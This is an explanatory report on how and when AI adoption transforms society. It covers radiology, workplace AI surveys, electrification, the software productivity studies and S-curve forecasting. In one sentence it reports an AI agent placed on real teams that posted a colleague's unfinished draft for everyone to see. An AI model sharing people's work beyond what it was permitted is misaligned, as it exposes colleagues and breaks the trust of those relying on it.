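# When AI Changes Society: Forecasting the Timing and Triggers of Adoption, and the Role of Public Reaction and Crisis

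## What do "transformative AI" and "adoption" mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose use changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Economists, historians of technology, AI researchers and policy analysts try to forecast whether and when this will happen. They often misunderstand one another because some have in mind a system that works in a laboratory, while others mean a tool that half the workforce relies on. The delay between the two can be short or last for decades, and much of the disagreement about AI's future is about this delay.

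The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. His short definition covers any AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He conceded that this leaves a lot of room for judgment, so he added a longer definition with three ways to qualify. AI might do all the work of human scientists, without human help, in developing another technology that drives such a transition. It might perform, at roughly the cost of human labour, the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages worldwide. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, might drive the transition.

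That is a very high bar, and people tend to underestimate it. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it, partly because consultants and executives call almost any useful technology transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, noted that people were already describing AI this way, but judged that its effects at the time fell far short of those of an industrial revolution.

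Karnofsky's wording is also ambiguous. The short definition describes a change in the world, while the clause about jobs and wages describes an ability, which a system could have without anyone using it. The research institute Epoch defines transformative AI by ability, as AI that would bring such a change "if deployed widely", in a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, a research group that compared the competing definitions. Under Epoch's definition, an AI system could go unused for ten years and still count as transformative. Because this report asks when society will change, it uses the stricter reading from here on, in which AI is transformative only once it has brought about the change.

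Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a different idea because it is defined by what a system can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, mostly uses the term for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains. Of the several other definitions it lists, one requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Another compares AI with a well-educated adult across ten mental faculties, and gives GPT-4 a score of 27 percent and the later GPT-5 a score of 57 percent. In principle, a company could privately determine whether its system met any of these definitions before it had any customers.

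So AGI and transformative AI can each exist without the other. Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be the less restrictive term. A system that sped up scientific research enormously but could do little else might transform society without being general. A developer might also build AGI but keep it in-house for legal, regulatory or strategic reasons, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and society would then change little.

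### From invention to social change

Several steps separate an AI ability from a change in society. The best-known account of them is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to take decades to reshape the economy. Sarma and colleagues divide the process differently. The table compares the two schemes.

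| Narayanan and Kapoor | What happens | Nearest stage in Sarma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new AI method, such as the large language model, that extends what AI can do | Capability existence: a system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it |
| Innovation | Developers turn the method into products and applications | The passage from capability to deployment |
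| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use the technology | Operational deployment: the ability becomes part of widely used products or ways of working |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through the population, and firms, norms and laws may have to adjust | Operational deployment, and possibly the onset of societal transformation |

The match is loose, especially in the last row. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages are defined by use, while the final stage in the RAND scheme begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states on a significant scale. A technology can spread widely with little effect, or have a large effect with few users. Sarma and colleagues note that a dangerous capability, such as hacking, can do harm well before most people have access to it.

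Distinguishing between the stages resolves some disagreements. Sarma and colleagues observe that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. But there is still a factual dispute about how long the gaps between stages will last.

### One example, stage by stage

Software that reads medical scans has been through most of this path already, which makes it a good case to follow.

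As early as 2017, researchers released CheXNet, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays. *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Deena Mousa, Works in Progress, 2025) reports that it detects pneumonia more accurately than a panel of qualified radiologists, takes less than a second per scan, and is free. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had said that people should stop training radiologists.

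Innovation, the making of products, followed on a large scale. A typical product is Transpara, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes as a neural network for reading mammograms with regulatory clearance in both the United States and Europe. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared about 1,400 medical devices that use AI, and Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* puts radiology's share at about three-quarters. That count makes the field look slightly more advanced than it is, because most of the products that Mousa surveyed look for a single finding in a single type of image, and a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

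Adoption happens when a particular hospital decides to use one of these products, and the obstacles at this stage are less scientific. A model's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on images from a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data, so each buyer has to test it again. American malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Adoption has been easier in Sweden. In the MASAI trial, which enrolled 106,000 women, software scored mammograms for risk and sent each one to either one or two radiologists, while standard practice always uses two. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported method found 29 percent more cancers and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Fewer cancers were also found between screening rounds, 82 compared with 93, though the difference is small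 and the trial was designed to show only that the new method was no worse. Many Swedish regions have since begun to use it. The trial's leader, Kristina Lång, says the barrier to starting is rather low because, in principle, a clinic only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems.

Diffusion is the sum of such decisions, and in the United States it is perhaps halfway complete. A survey in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) found that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022. Mousa cites a 2024 estimate that 48 percent of radiologists use AI at all. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports on a survey of 215 breast-imaging specialists, about 47 percent of whom had adopted AI to detect cancer. These figures do not show a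 trend, because the Pew survey counts hospitals and the others count doctors. A doctor who opened the software once may also count the same as one who relies on it all day.

The radiology job market shows little sign of transformation. American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts in 2025, and average pay had risen by more than 48 percent in ten years. Mousa points out that reading images took up only 36 percent of radiologists' time in one study of three hospitals, and that doctors order more scans when scans become quicker.

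An older case in the same field shows that a technology can spread widely without much benefit, so the share of users alone is not enough to judge its success. The FDA approved an early kind of computer-aided mammogram reading in 1998. In 2001 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, began paying radiologists about $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 the software was used on about 74 percent of the country's mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics with the software performed 20 percent more biopsies and detected no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

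### How use spreads

Diffusion usually follows an S-curve. At first only a few people use a new technology, and the share of users grows slowly. Growth then speeds up as existing users show others what the technology is good for and prices fall. Adoption levels off at a ceiling when nearly everyone who wants the technology has it. Personal computers, the internet and smartphones all followed roughly this path. In the simplest version of the curve, growth is fastest when use is at half the ceiling. Forecasters can learn little from the early part of the curve about where the ceiling lies.

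Adoption of some technologies rises more steeply because of complementarity in adoption: each new user makes the technology more worthwhile for the next. The telephone is the standard example. People also differ in their threshold, the share of others who must act before they will join in. If many people have similar thresholds, a small push can lead a whole population to adopt.

AI is probably a general-purpose technology, one that many sectors can use but must reorganise around to gain much from. In the classic example, from the economic historian Paul David's study of electrification (retold by Narayanan and Kapoor), factory owners saw little benefit from electric power until they redesigned the whole layout of their factories. The researcher Ben Garfinkel, quoted by Convergence Analysis, adds that general-purpose technologies also tend to spawn complementary inventions and have much room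 for technical improvement. He reserves "revolutionary" for the few, such as domesticated crops and the steam engine, that changed the nature of production itself. Transformative AI would have to join that shorter list, so matching the effect of electricity might not be enough.

### What AI can already do

By late 2026, AI capability, meaning what a system can do when tested, had moved far ahead of ordinary use. In September, Mollick judged in *The Overhang* (2026) that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic could reliably do weeks of human work under proper guidance. He had one turn a text-only computer game from 1977 into a playable 3D adventure, and another rebuild the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D from videos, photographs and catalogues. In November, a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859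 that betting markets had not expected to be proved until 2035. In Mollick's *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), published the same month, executives describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive with AI than a year earlier, inside companies that do not know how to coordinate them. AI systems still have weaknesses. An agent that Google researchers placed on more than 20 real teams for five months got a lot of work done, but it also posted a colleague's unfinished draft for everyone to see.

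This gap between what AI can already do and how it is used is called capability overhang. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) measures it by the value that people, businesses and countries capture from AI, while Mollick measures it by what they do with the models. Both treat the gap as an untapped opportunity. But the technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suggests that OpenAI talks about a gap to avoid admitting that it lacks a product that clearly fits what customers want.

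Evans has a point, and OpenAI does have products to sell. The scan-reading software was less accurate on images from unfamiliar hospitals than on test images, so some of what looked like unused ability did not exist. But it is harder to dismiss the whole overhang this way. The small teams in Mollick's account use the same models as everyone else in their companies, which suggests the organisation is the obstacle. However, his evidence is what executives told him, and he does not measure output.

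### Triggers and crises

If much of the ability already exists, something still has to turn it into use. That may be many individual decisions that slowly add up, or it may be a trigger, an event after which adoption speeds up or slows down sharply. Triggers can be mundane, and Medicare's decision to pay $7 a mammogram is a fair candidate. They can also work against a technology. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new curbs on trading. Sarma and colleagues use "trigger" differently, to mean an agreed signal for a government to rethink its plans, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own.

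A crisis is a sudden, serious threat, such as an epidemic, a war or a financial crash, that leaves people little time to decide and makes their usual way of doing things unworkable. It need not involve AI, and it is a trigger only if adoption changes course afterwards. If AI is involved in the harm, and the harm stops short of catastrophe, the event may be a warning shot that moves society to restrain the technology. A backlash is public hostility strong enough to restrict or delay a technology, and it can build up without any single event.

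Today's systems can already do much more than people ask of them, so the open questions are largely about use. When, if ever, will use catch up with ability? In what order will the social changes arrive, and what will trigger them? Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that a technology's social effects come from how people live with it rather than from its design, so the order may not be predictable from the design.

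## How fast is AI spreading, and what sets the pace?

In May 2026, 45 percent of American workers used generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, in their jobs, but it assisted only 6.3 percent of the hours Americans worked. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) takes both figures from the Real-Time Population Survey. The survey team also estimated that AI saved 2.2 percent of all work hours, which averages about two hours in a 40-hour week for each user. People who call the spread of AI unprecedented tend to be thinking of the share of workers who use it, while those who call it slow point to the shares of hours assisted and saved.

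### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of AI use at work in the United States range from 17 to 78 percent, and most come from four surveys. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks employed adults "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, FRED, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*). Gallup asks employees how often they use AI and counts anyone who uses it at least a few times a year (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's results for the spring.

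The other two surveys cover firms. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the official count of businesses that use AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares that count with a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of senior executives that gives large employers more weight.

| Who answers | What counts as use | Latest result |
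|---|---|---|
| Workers aged 18 to 64, nearly 14,000 over four quarterly rounds | Any use of generative AI for the job | 45% (May 2026) |
| Employees, 23,717 in the February 2026 round | Use of AI at work at least a few times a year | 52% (spring 2026), with 30% using it a few times a week or more and 15% daily |
| Firms of all sizes, about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025 | Use of AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17–20% (December 2025 to May 2026), with 20–23% expecting to use it within six months |
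| Senior executives, with each firm weighted by its number of employees | Any use of AI by the firm | 78% (November 2025), or 54% for large language models alone |

Estimates of AI use differ partly because some count firms and others count people. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees. Firms with 250 or more employees make up about 1 percent of the total but employ 56 percent of the workforce, and the Census counts every firm equally, regardless of size. Large firms also use AI more. In Poleg's dashboard of Census data for August 2026, about a fifth of the smallest firms use AI, compared with over a third of the largest.

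Allen thinks these differences probably explain a considerable share of the gap between the firm survey and the executive survey, but later Census figures suggest they explain less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, reports that 18 percent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Weighting therefore closes 14 points of a 60-point gap. Much of the rest presumably comes from how the question is worded and who answers it. When the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from AI in "producing goods or services" to AI in any business function, the figure for manufacturing more than doubled. Allen also notes that executives may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI.

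How often people use AI matters as much as whether they use it, and daily use is growing proportionally faster than overall use. Gallup found that the share of people using AI daily rose from 8 to 15 percent in the year to spring 2026, while the share using it at all rose from 40 to 52 percent. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports a separate study by Gallup and two partner organisations that puts weekly use at 28 percent.

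Even people who use AI often can use it for only a few of their tasks. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), by the economists behind the Real-Time Population Survey, showed respondents the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which of them AI regularly helped with. It describes AI use as widespread but shallow. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but fewer than 3 percent of tasks are done with AI by a majority of the people who do them. Two people with the same job often differ completely in their AI use, and age, education and sex explain little of the difference. Experience seems to explain more, since people who have used AI for six months or longer use it for more of their tasks. If experience causes the wider use, beginners should use AI for more tasks as they gain practice, without any further push.

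The share of managers who use generative AI at work rose from 50 to 72 percent in the year to spring 2026, according to FRED. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* puts the AI-assisted share of scientists' working time at 10 percent, up from 4 percent, but this measure fluctuates and was 13 percent one quarter earlier. The way people work has changed less. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in how they collaborate or how much mental effort their work takes.

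### Compared with the computer and the internet

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) compares the spread of AI with that of the personal computer and the internet. The first mass-market personal computer reached early buyers in 1981, and it took another 20 years for most American homes to have one. The internet took about five years to reach the level of use that AI reached in two. Appel, McCrory and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells AI, but they rely on Bick, Blandin and Deming for the benchmark.

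Epoch AI, in *After the ChatGPT Moment*, compared AI with a century of household technologies. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70 percent of American homes and the telephone about six, but the typical time fell from around 40 years in 1900 to 17 years in 2000. On that trend, ChatGPT would have taken ten and a half years to reach 30 percent of Americans, but Epoch AI estimates that 30 percent were using it weekly after about two and a half. The trend also implies that reaching half would take about twelve years, but in May 2026, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, 62 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI at work or at home.

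The comparison is imperfect because Epoch AI's historical data cover households that owned a technology, often at considerable expense, while the ChatGPT data cover people who opened a website on a device they already had. A family that wanted electric light in 1910 also had to wait for someone to run a wire to the house.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the "rapid adoption" reading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that "Deployment is not diffusion". They criticize a popular chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in two months, far faster than Instagram, Spotify and Netflix. The comparison is misleading because Instagram was of little use until one's friends had joined, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix required a subscription. A year later, they write, ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million users. They also report that fewer than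 1 percent of users were using its more capable "thinking" models on a given day, almost a year after their release.

The criticism of the chart is sound, but later evidence weakens the other two points. ChatGPT's growth picked up again, and by Epoch AI's figures it went from 110 million users in January 2024 to 500 million in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that use of thinking models rose dramatically after OpenAI added a switch in GPT-5 that selects one automatically, so the earlier slow uptake was partly due to a badly designed menu and not only to people learning slowly.

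People have clearly gained access to AI faster than they did to the computer or the internet, but access has never been the main concern of those who expect slow change.

### The case for slow diffusion

Narayanan, who expects AI to spread slowly, told the publisher Tim O'Reilly that adoption follows a different logic from technical advances. It depends on how quickly people change their behaviour and organisations find new ways to do business, and a better model does little to speed up either. He and Kapoor therefore say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change whether people accept their view.

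AI adoption is slower in safety-critical work, where mistakes can be serious and someone has to answer for them. The task survey supports this. Standard predictions based on job content put AI use among medical secretaries at 61 percent, but only 16.8 percent use it. Use is also lower than predicted for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance, where privacy rules and the consequences of errors are major concerns. Special education teachers (71 percent) and laundry workers (49 percent) use AI about twice as much as predicted. Bick and his co-authors suggest that people who can decide how they work find uses that nobody foresaw. If so, needing permission limits AI use more than the difficulty of the task does.

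Doctors have more freedom than their secretaries to decide how they work, but they are also liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only 12 percent asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Malpractice law, professional codes and device regulation all discourage wider use.

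Regulation slows the spread of AI unevenly, though. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised, only three had been tested for whether they improved patients' health, according to Clinical Research News' *Global Effort to Overhaul Regulatory Framework for AI Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA doesn't regulate administrative software, wellness apps or many tools that advise doctors, and Stanford Medicine (2025) points out that a mental-health chatbot can reach millions of people without any proof that it is safe or accurate. A hospital may therefore spend a year approving software that reads scans while its patients are already consulting chatbots.

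The hardest obstacle is reorganisation, because it often requires many parties to act together. American air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the consequences of the delay. Narayanan and Kapoor add that earlier software has already sped up the parts of office work that are easiest to speed up. People often apply AI to those same parts, which leaves the real bottleneck, such as a required approval, in place.

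### Electric motors and the J-curve

The classic precedent is the electrification of factories, which Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took roughly two more decades to reach half.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shaft could reach them, so owners stacked them on several floors close to the engine, and the shaft and belts all turned even when only one machine was in use. The first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel, but the large gains came when engineers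 gave each machine its own small motor. A factory could then be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and one machine could stop without stopping the others.

That required new buildings, and engineers who knew how to design them. Scrapping a working steam plant also made little financial sense, so many owners waited until theirs wore out. When the redesign finally spread in the 1920s, manufacturing productivity surged, and David attributed about half of the acceleration to the new motors. He wanted to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990, and he thought it was too early for them to have done more.

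Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of how this kind of delay distorts productivity statistics in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). Suppose a firm has 100 workers and makes 100 units a day. It adopts a new technology and takes ten people off production to clean up data, retrain colleagues and redesign the work. Output drops to 90 with the same payroll, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent. The ten are building something valuable, but statisticians do not count it as output because it is intangible. Two years later all 100 are back in production, the new process works, and output reaches 120. Measured productivity rises by a third, which overstates the improvement because the statistics leave out the earlier investment that made it possible. On a graph, the dip and the later rise look like a J.

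The general version, slightly simplified, is:

measured productivity growth = true productivity growth − (*i* × growth of unmeasured investment) + (*k* × growth of unmeasured capital)

Here *i* is the value of the unmeasured investment as a share of output, and *k* is the share of output that the accumulated intangible capital earns. Early on, firms increase their investment rapidly but have accumulated little capital, so the middle term dominates and the official figures are too low. Later, the investment levels off and the capital is large, so the official figures are too high. For computer hardware and software, the three economists estimated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16 percent higher than the official level.

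Economists usually cite the J-curve in support of slow change, but the theory doesn't specify how long the dip in measured productivity lasts. People who expect fast change could equally cite it to argue that AI is already producing real gains that the statistics don't capture. The theory is also hard to test during the dip, because we would expect disappointing productivity figures from a useless technology too.

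### The case for fast diffusion

Those who expect fast change think AI lacks the features that made electrification slow. Motors had to be built, shipped and installed, whereas a new AI model reaches every customer on the day of its release over existing connections. Epoch AI found that nearly all paid traffic to Anthropic's models through one large marketplace moved to the newest model within two months. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree. They write that people in the 1990s had years to get used to the internet while prices fell, but that AI has removed this buffer, so everyone must keep deciding whether to use it. They think this has made diffusion only slightly faster.

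Competition also pushes firms to adopt AI, because a firm that would prefer to wait cannot do so if its rivals are cutting costs. Managers have acted as if they believe this. Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who would not adopt the tools. In payment data from the company Ramp, nearly 40 percent of American businesses were paying for AI by mid-2025, and Epoch AI fitted an S-curve to the data that reached about 80 percent by 2028. That forecast deserves little weight because Ramp's customers are probably early adopters, the Census Bureau found only half that share of businesses using AI at the end of the year, and the curve's ceiling is a guess at this early stage. Competition can also speed up adoption without much benefit to anyone. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer briefs, neither gains an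 advantage and the judge has more to read.

The most important argument, if it holds, is that a sufficiently capable AI can do its own integration work. In the past, firms needed scarce skilled people to work out how to use a new technology. Appel and colleagues credit the economist Anton Korinek with the observation that AI might do this itself and so spread faster. They also suggest that firms struggle to give models the right context because the relevant information sits in scattered files or in employees' heads, and that fixing this may require costly work on data and organisation. In 2025, people still did much of that work. OpenAI sent its own engineers to the tractor maker John Deere, and to farmers directly, to fit its models to their needs. Narayanan and Kapoor interpret such visits as the company accepting that adoption takes hard work. An optimist about AI would reply that these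 engineers are doing software work, which is what AI does best.

Slow diffusion hardly matters in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress in which a company develops superhuman AI largely inside its own laboratory. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay comparing this scenario with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, explains that they instead see AI as improving through feedback from real use, so it cannot advance far beyond what customers are using. They argue that even self-improving AI would face outside bottlenecks, because better technical design does not remove a legal requirement or supply a missing dataset. But they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

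### What happened to programmers

Software development is the best available test, because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records of what they produce. Two large studies from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output within twelve months. His measure was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues check before they become part of the product. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company hit its target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 (2.09 times).

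The typical pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers were not splitting their work into smaller pieces to please their managers. New features and bug fixes grew faster than routine maintenance, and longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. How much of the doubling in output AI caused is less certain. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of colleagues in the same month whose AI use had not changed, and their main estimate is a 46 percent increase. Two stricter methods give increases of only about 14 to 18 percent, and neither result is statistically solid, though the researchers think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use.

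The timing of the gain fits the slow case, since almost nothing changed when the order went out. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer began to use AI, and most of the remaining gain came with accumulated use. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although productive people may simply use AI more. AI raised output by 44 percent in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain that could be due to chance. This matches the pattern among David's factory owners, who did better with a new building than with a motor in an old one. The setting was also favourable, since the company sells AI features itself and put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools.

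*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how three generations of AI tools, from automatic line completion to agents that work alone, affected both the writing of code and the release of software. The study matched more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with similar developers observed one year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations wrote 17 times as many lines of code, saved 2.8 times as many sets of changes ("commits", the 180 percent increase in the study's headline) and opened 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published only 1.3 times as many releases, the finished versions that users can install. The number of new apps mostly rose in four large app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

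The two studies agree more than they seem to. Both find that pull requests, which come midway through the production chain, roughly doubled. He et al. did not go on to measure how much more the company shipped or sold.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by weak links. Each stage combines what arrives from the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. They estimate σ at 0.25, which is very low. In the standard formula, with AI's output *A* and human effort *H* given equal weight for the sake of illustration, the output of a stage is:

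*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *A* doubles and *H* stays the same, *Y* rises by 21 percent. If *A* becomes infinite, *Y* rises by only 26 percent. Most of the gain comes from the first doubling, and after that people are the limit. The results for successive tools fit this pattern. Automatic completion raised commits by 36 percent and releases by 10 percent, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. The effect on commits was five times as large, but the effect on releases was only three times as large.

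The formula assumes that human effort stays necessary, but the company that He and colleagues studied shows how that can change. The volume of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as much to read. The company responded by using AI for much of the checking. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and the share with a human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without a comment. Within a year, human review had become less of a bottleneck, as the fast case predicts. The rate at which developers had to undo changes stayed flat, but that is a crude measure of quality, and some software faults take years to surface.

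Both studies end by May 2026, before models could reliably do weeks of guided work. Together, they support the slow case on finished output so far. Automated review is the best sign that this might not last.

### What would decide between the two cases

The two sides disagree about how long a new AI capability takes to change what established organisations produce. If outside constraints set the pace, this delay should stay about the same with each new generation of AI, but if AI can do its own integration work, the delay should shrink. Higher adoption figures will not settle the disagreement because both sides expect them, and neither will weak productivity statistics, because the J-curve allows for them.

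The evidence on whether model launches change AI's effects on programmers is thin and contradictory. Demirer and colleagues find that the effects on programmers' activity follow the timing of major launches. A study by He and colleagues finds no extra gain for AI users after any of three launches, but by then so few developers at the company worked without AI that the comparison group was very small.

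A good first test would be to repeat the GitHub study with late-2026 tools. If releases and their use began to catch up with the amount of code, without more reviewers or more failures, the human bottleneck would be easing. If code multiplied again and releases stayed near 1.3 times their old level, the slow case would be much stronger. Software is the easiest field for AI, though, so Narayanan and Kapoor could be wrong about software and still be right about hospitals. The 16.8 percent figure for medical secretaries is the one to watch there. Bick and his co-authors plan to update their figures with each new survey round, and a rapid climb towards the predicted 61 percent, with privacy and liability rules unchanged, would be very hard to reconcile with the slow case.

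## Why is the timing so hard to forecast?

The slow and fast cases differ over how soon AI use will climb and how high it will go. Extending an S-curve through the adoption figures so far can't show which is right, for a mathematical reason. Forecasters therefore also poll experts, run forecasting tournaments and build models of AI progress, with mixed results.

### Two curves with the same start

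The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function. For a technology that 1 percent of people use in year 0, it is:

*y*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + ((*K* − 1)/1) · exp(−*rt*))

Here *y* is the percentage of people who use the technology after *t* years, *K* is the ceiling on that percentage, and *r* sets the speed of early growth. The table shows two imaginary technologies, a specialist tool that no more than 20 percent of people will ever use and a product that almost everyone will eventually use.

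| Year | Use with *K* = 20, *r* = 0.75 | Use with *K* = 90, *r* = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 4 | 10.3% | 14.0% |
| 6 | 16.5% | 38.6% |
| 8 | 19.1% | 67.7% |

After two years, the two technologies' adoption curves differ by a tenth of a percentage point. At that level of adoption, a survey of 2,000 people has a margin of error of almost a full point, and telling the curves apart would take well over 100,000 respondents. Six years later, one technology has more than three times as many users as the other.

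The growth equation behind the formula shows why:

growth per year = *r* × *y* × (1 − *y*/*K*)

The ceiling appears only in the last bracket. When 1 percent of people use the technology, that bracket equals 0.95 for the specialist tool and 0.99 for the mass product, so a slightly higher *r* for the specialist tool would offset the difference. The bracket matters only once use is a sizeable fraction of the ceiling. The specialist tool grows fastest at 10 percent use, just before year 4, and the mass product at 45 percent, more than six years in. The ceiling therefore becomes clear from the data only when about half of the spread is over.

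Forecasting from real data is even harder, because *r* and *K* change over time. A price cut raises the speed of adoption, *r*, and a better model may raise the ceiling, *K*, since a tool that can draft letters and keep accounts attracts more people than one that can only draft letters.

How much this matters for AI depends on the measure. Since 45 percent of American workers already use generative AI, the ceiling for the share of workers using it must be above 20 percent. But AI assists only 6.3 percent of work hours, about the level both curves reach in year 3. Work hours are a better indicator of economic change than the number of users, and their ceiling is much harder to guess.

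### One survey, two dates

A forecaster can also ask people who know the technology. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a much larger survey, of 2,778 AI researchers (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart et al., 2025). The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

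The survey's wording doesn't support slow adoption as the explanation for the 69 years between these dates. Both definitions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." The second question asked when machines could be built to carry out any occupation, whether or not anyone would use them. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless attribute the gap to adoption, writing that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment".

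Read literally, the two answers are also inconsistent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could do every occupation, and the 2116 date for occupations should be no later than the 2047 date for tasks. AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, so no individual contradicted themselves. The people who got the occupation question had first dated the automation of particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and had thought of a job likely to be among the last automated. Starting from a hard case may well have led them to give later dates. The word "occupation" may also have made respondents think of patients, employers and lawsuits, so that they factored in adoption despite the instruction not to. That is a guess, but if it is right, the 2116 figure mixes feasibility and adoption in unknown proportions, and those are the two things forecasters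 most need to separate.

Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year by which an event would have a 50 percent chance of happening, and others for the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. The second version tends to produce later dates. Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framing shifts forecasts by 10 to 15 years.

Each researcher supplied only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts must then choose how to fit a curve to each answer and how to combine thousands of curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) works through these choices and finds that pooling the task and occupation questions gives a median of 2073. The same set of answers can therefore support a headline date of 2047, 2073 or 2116.

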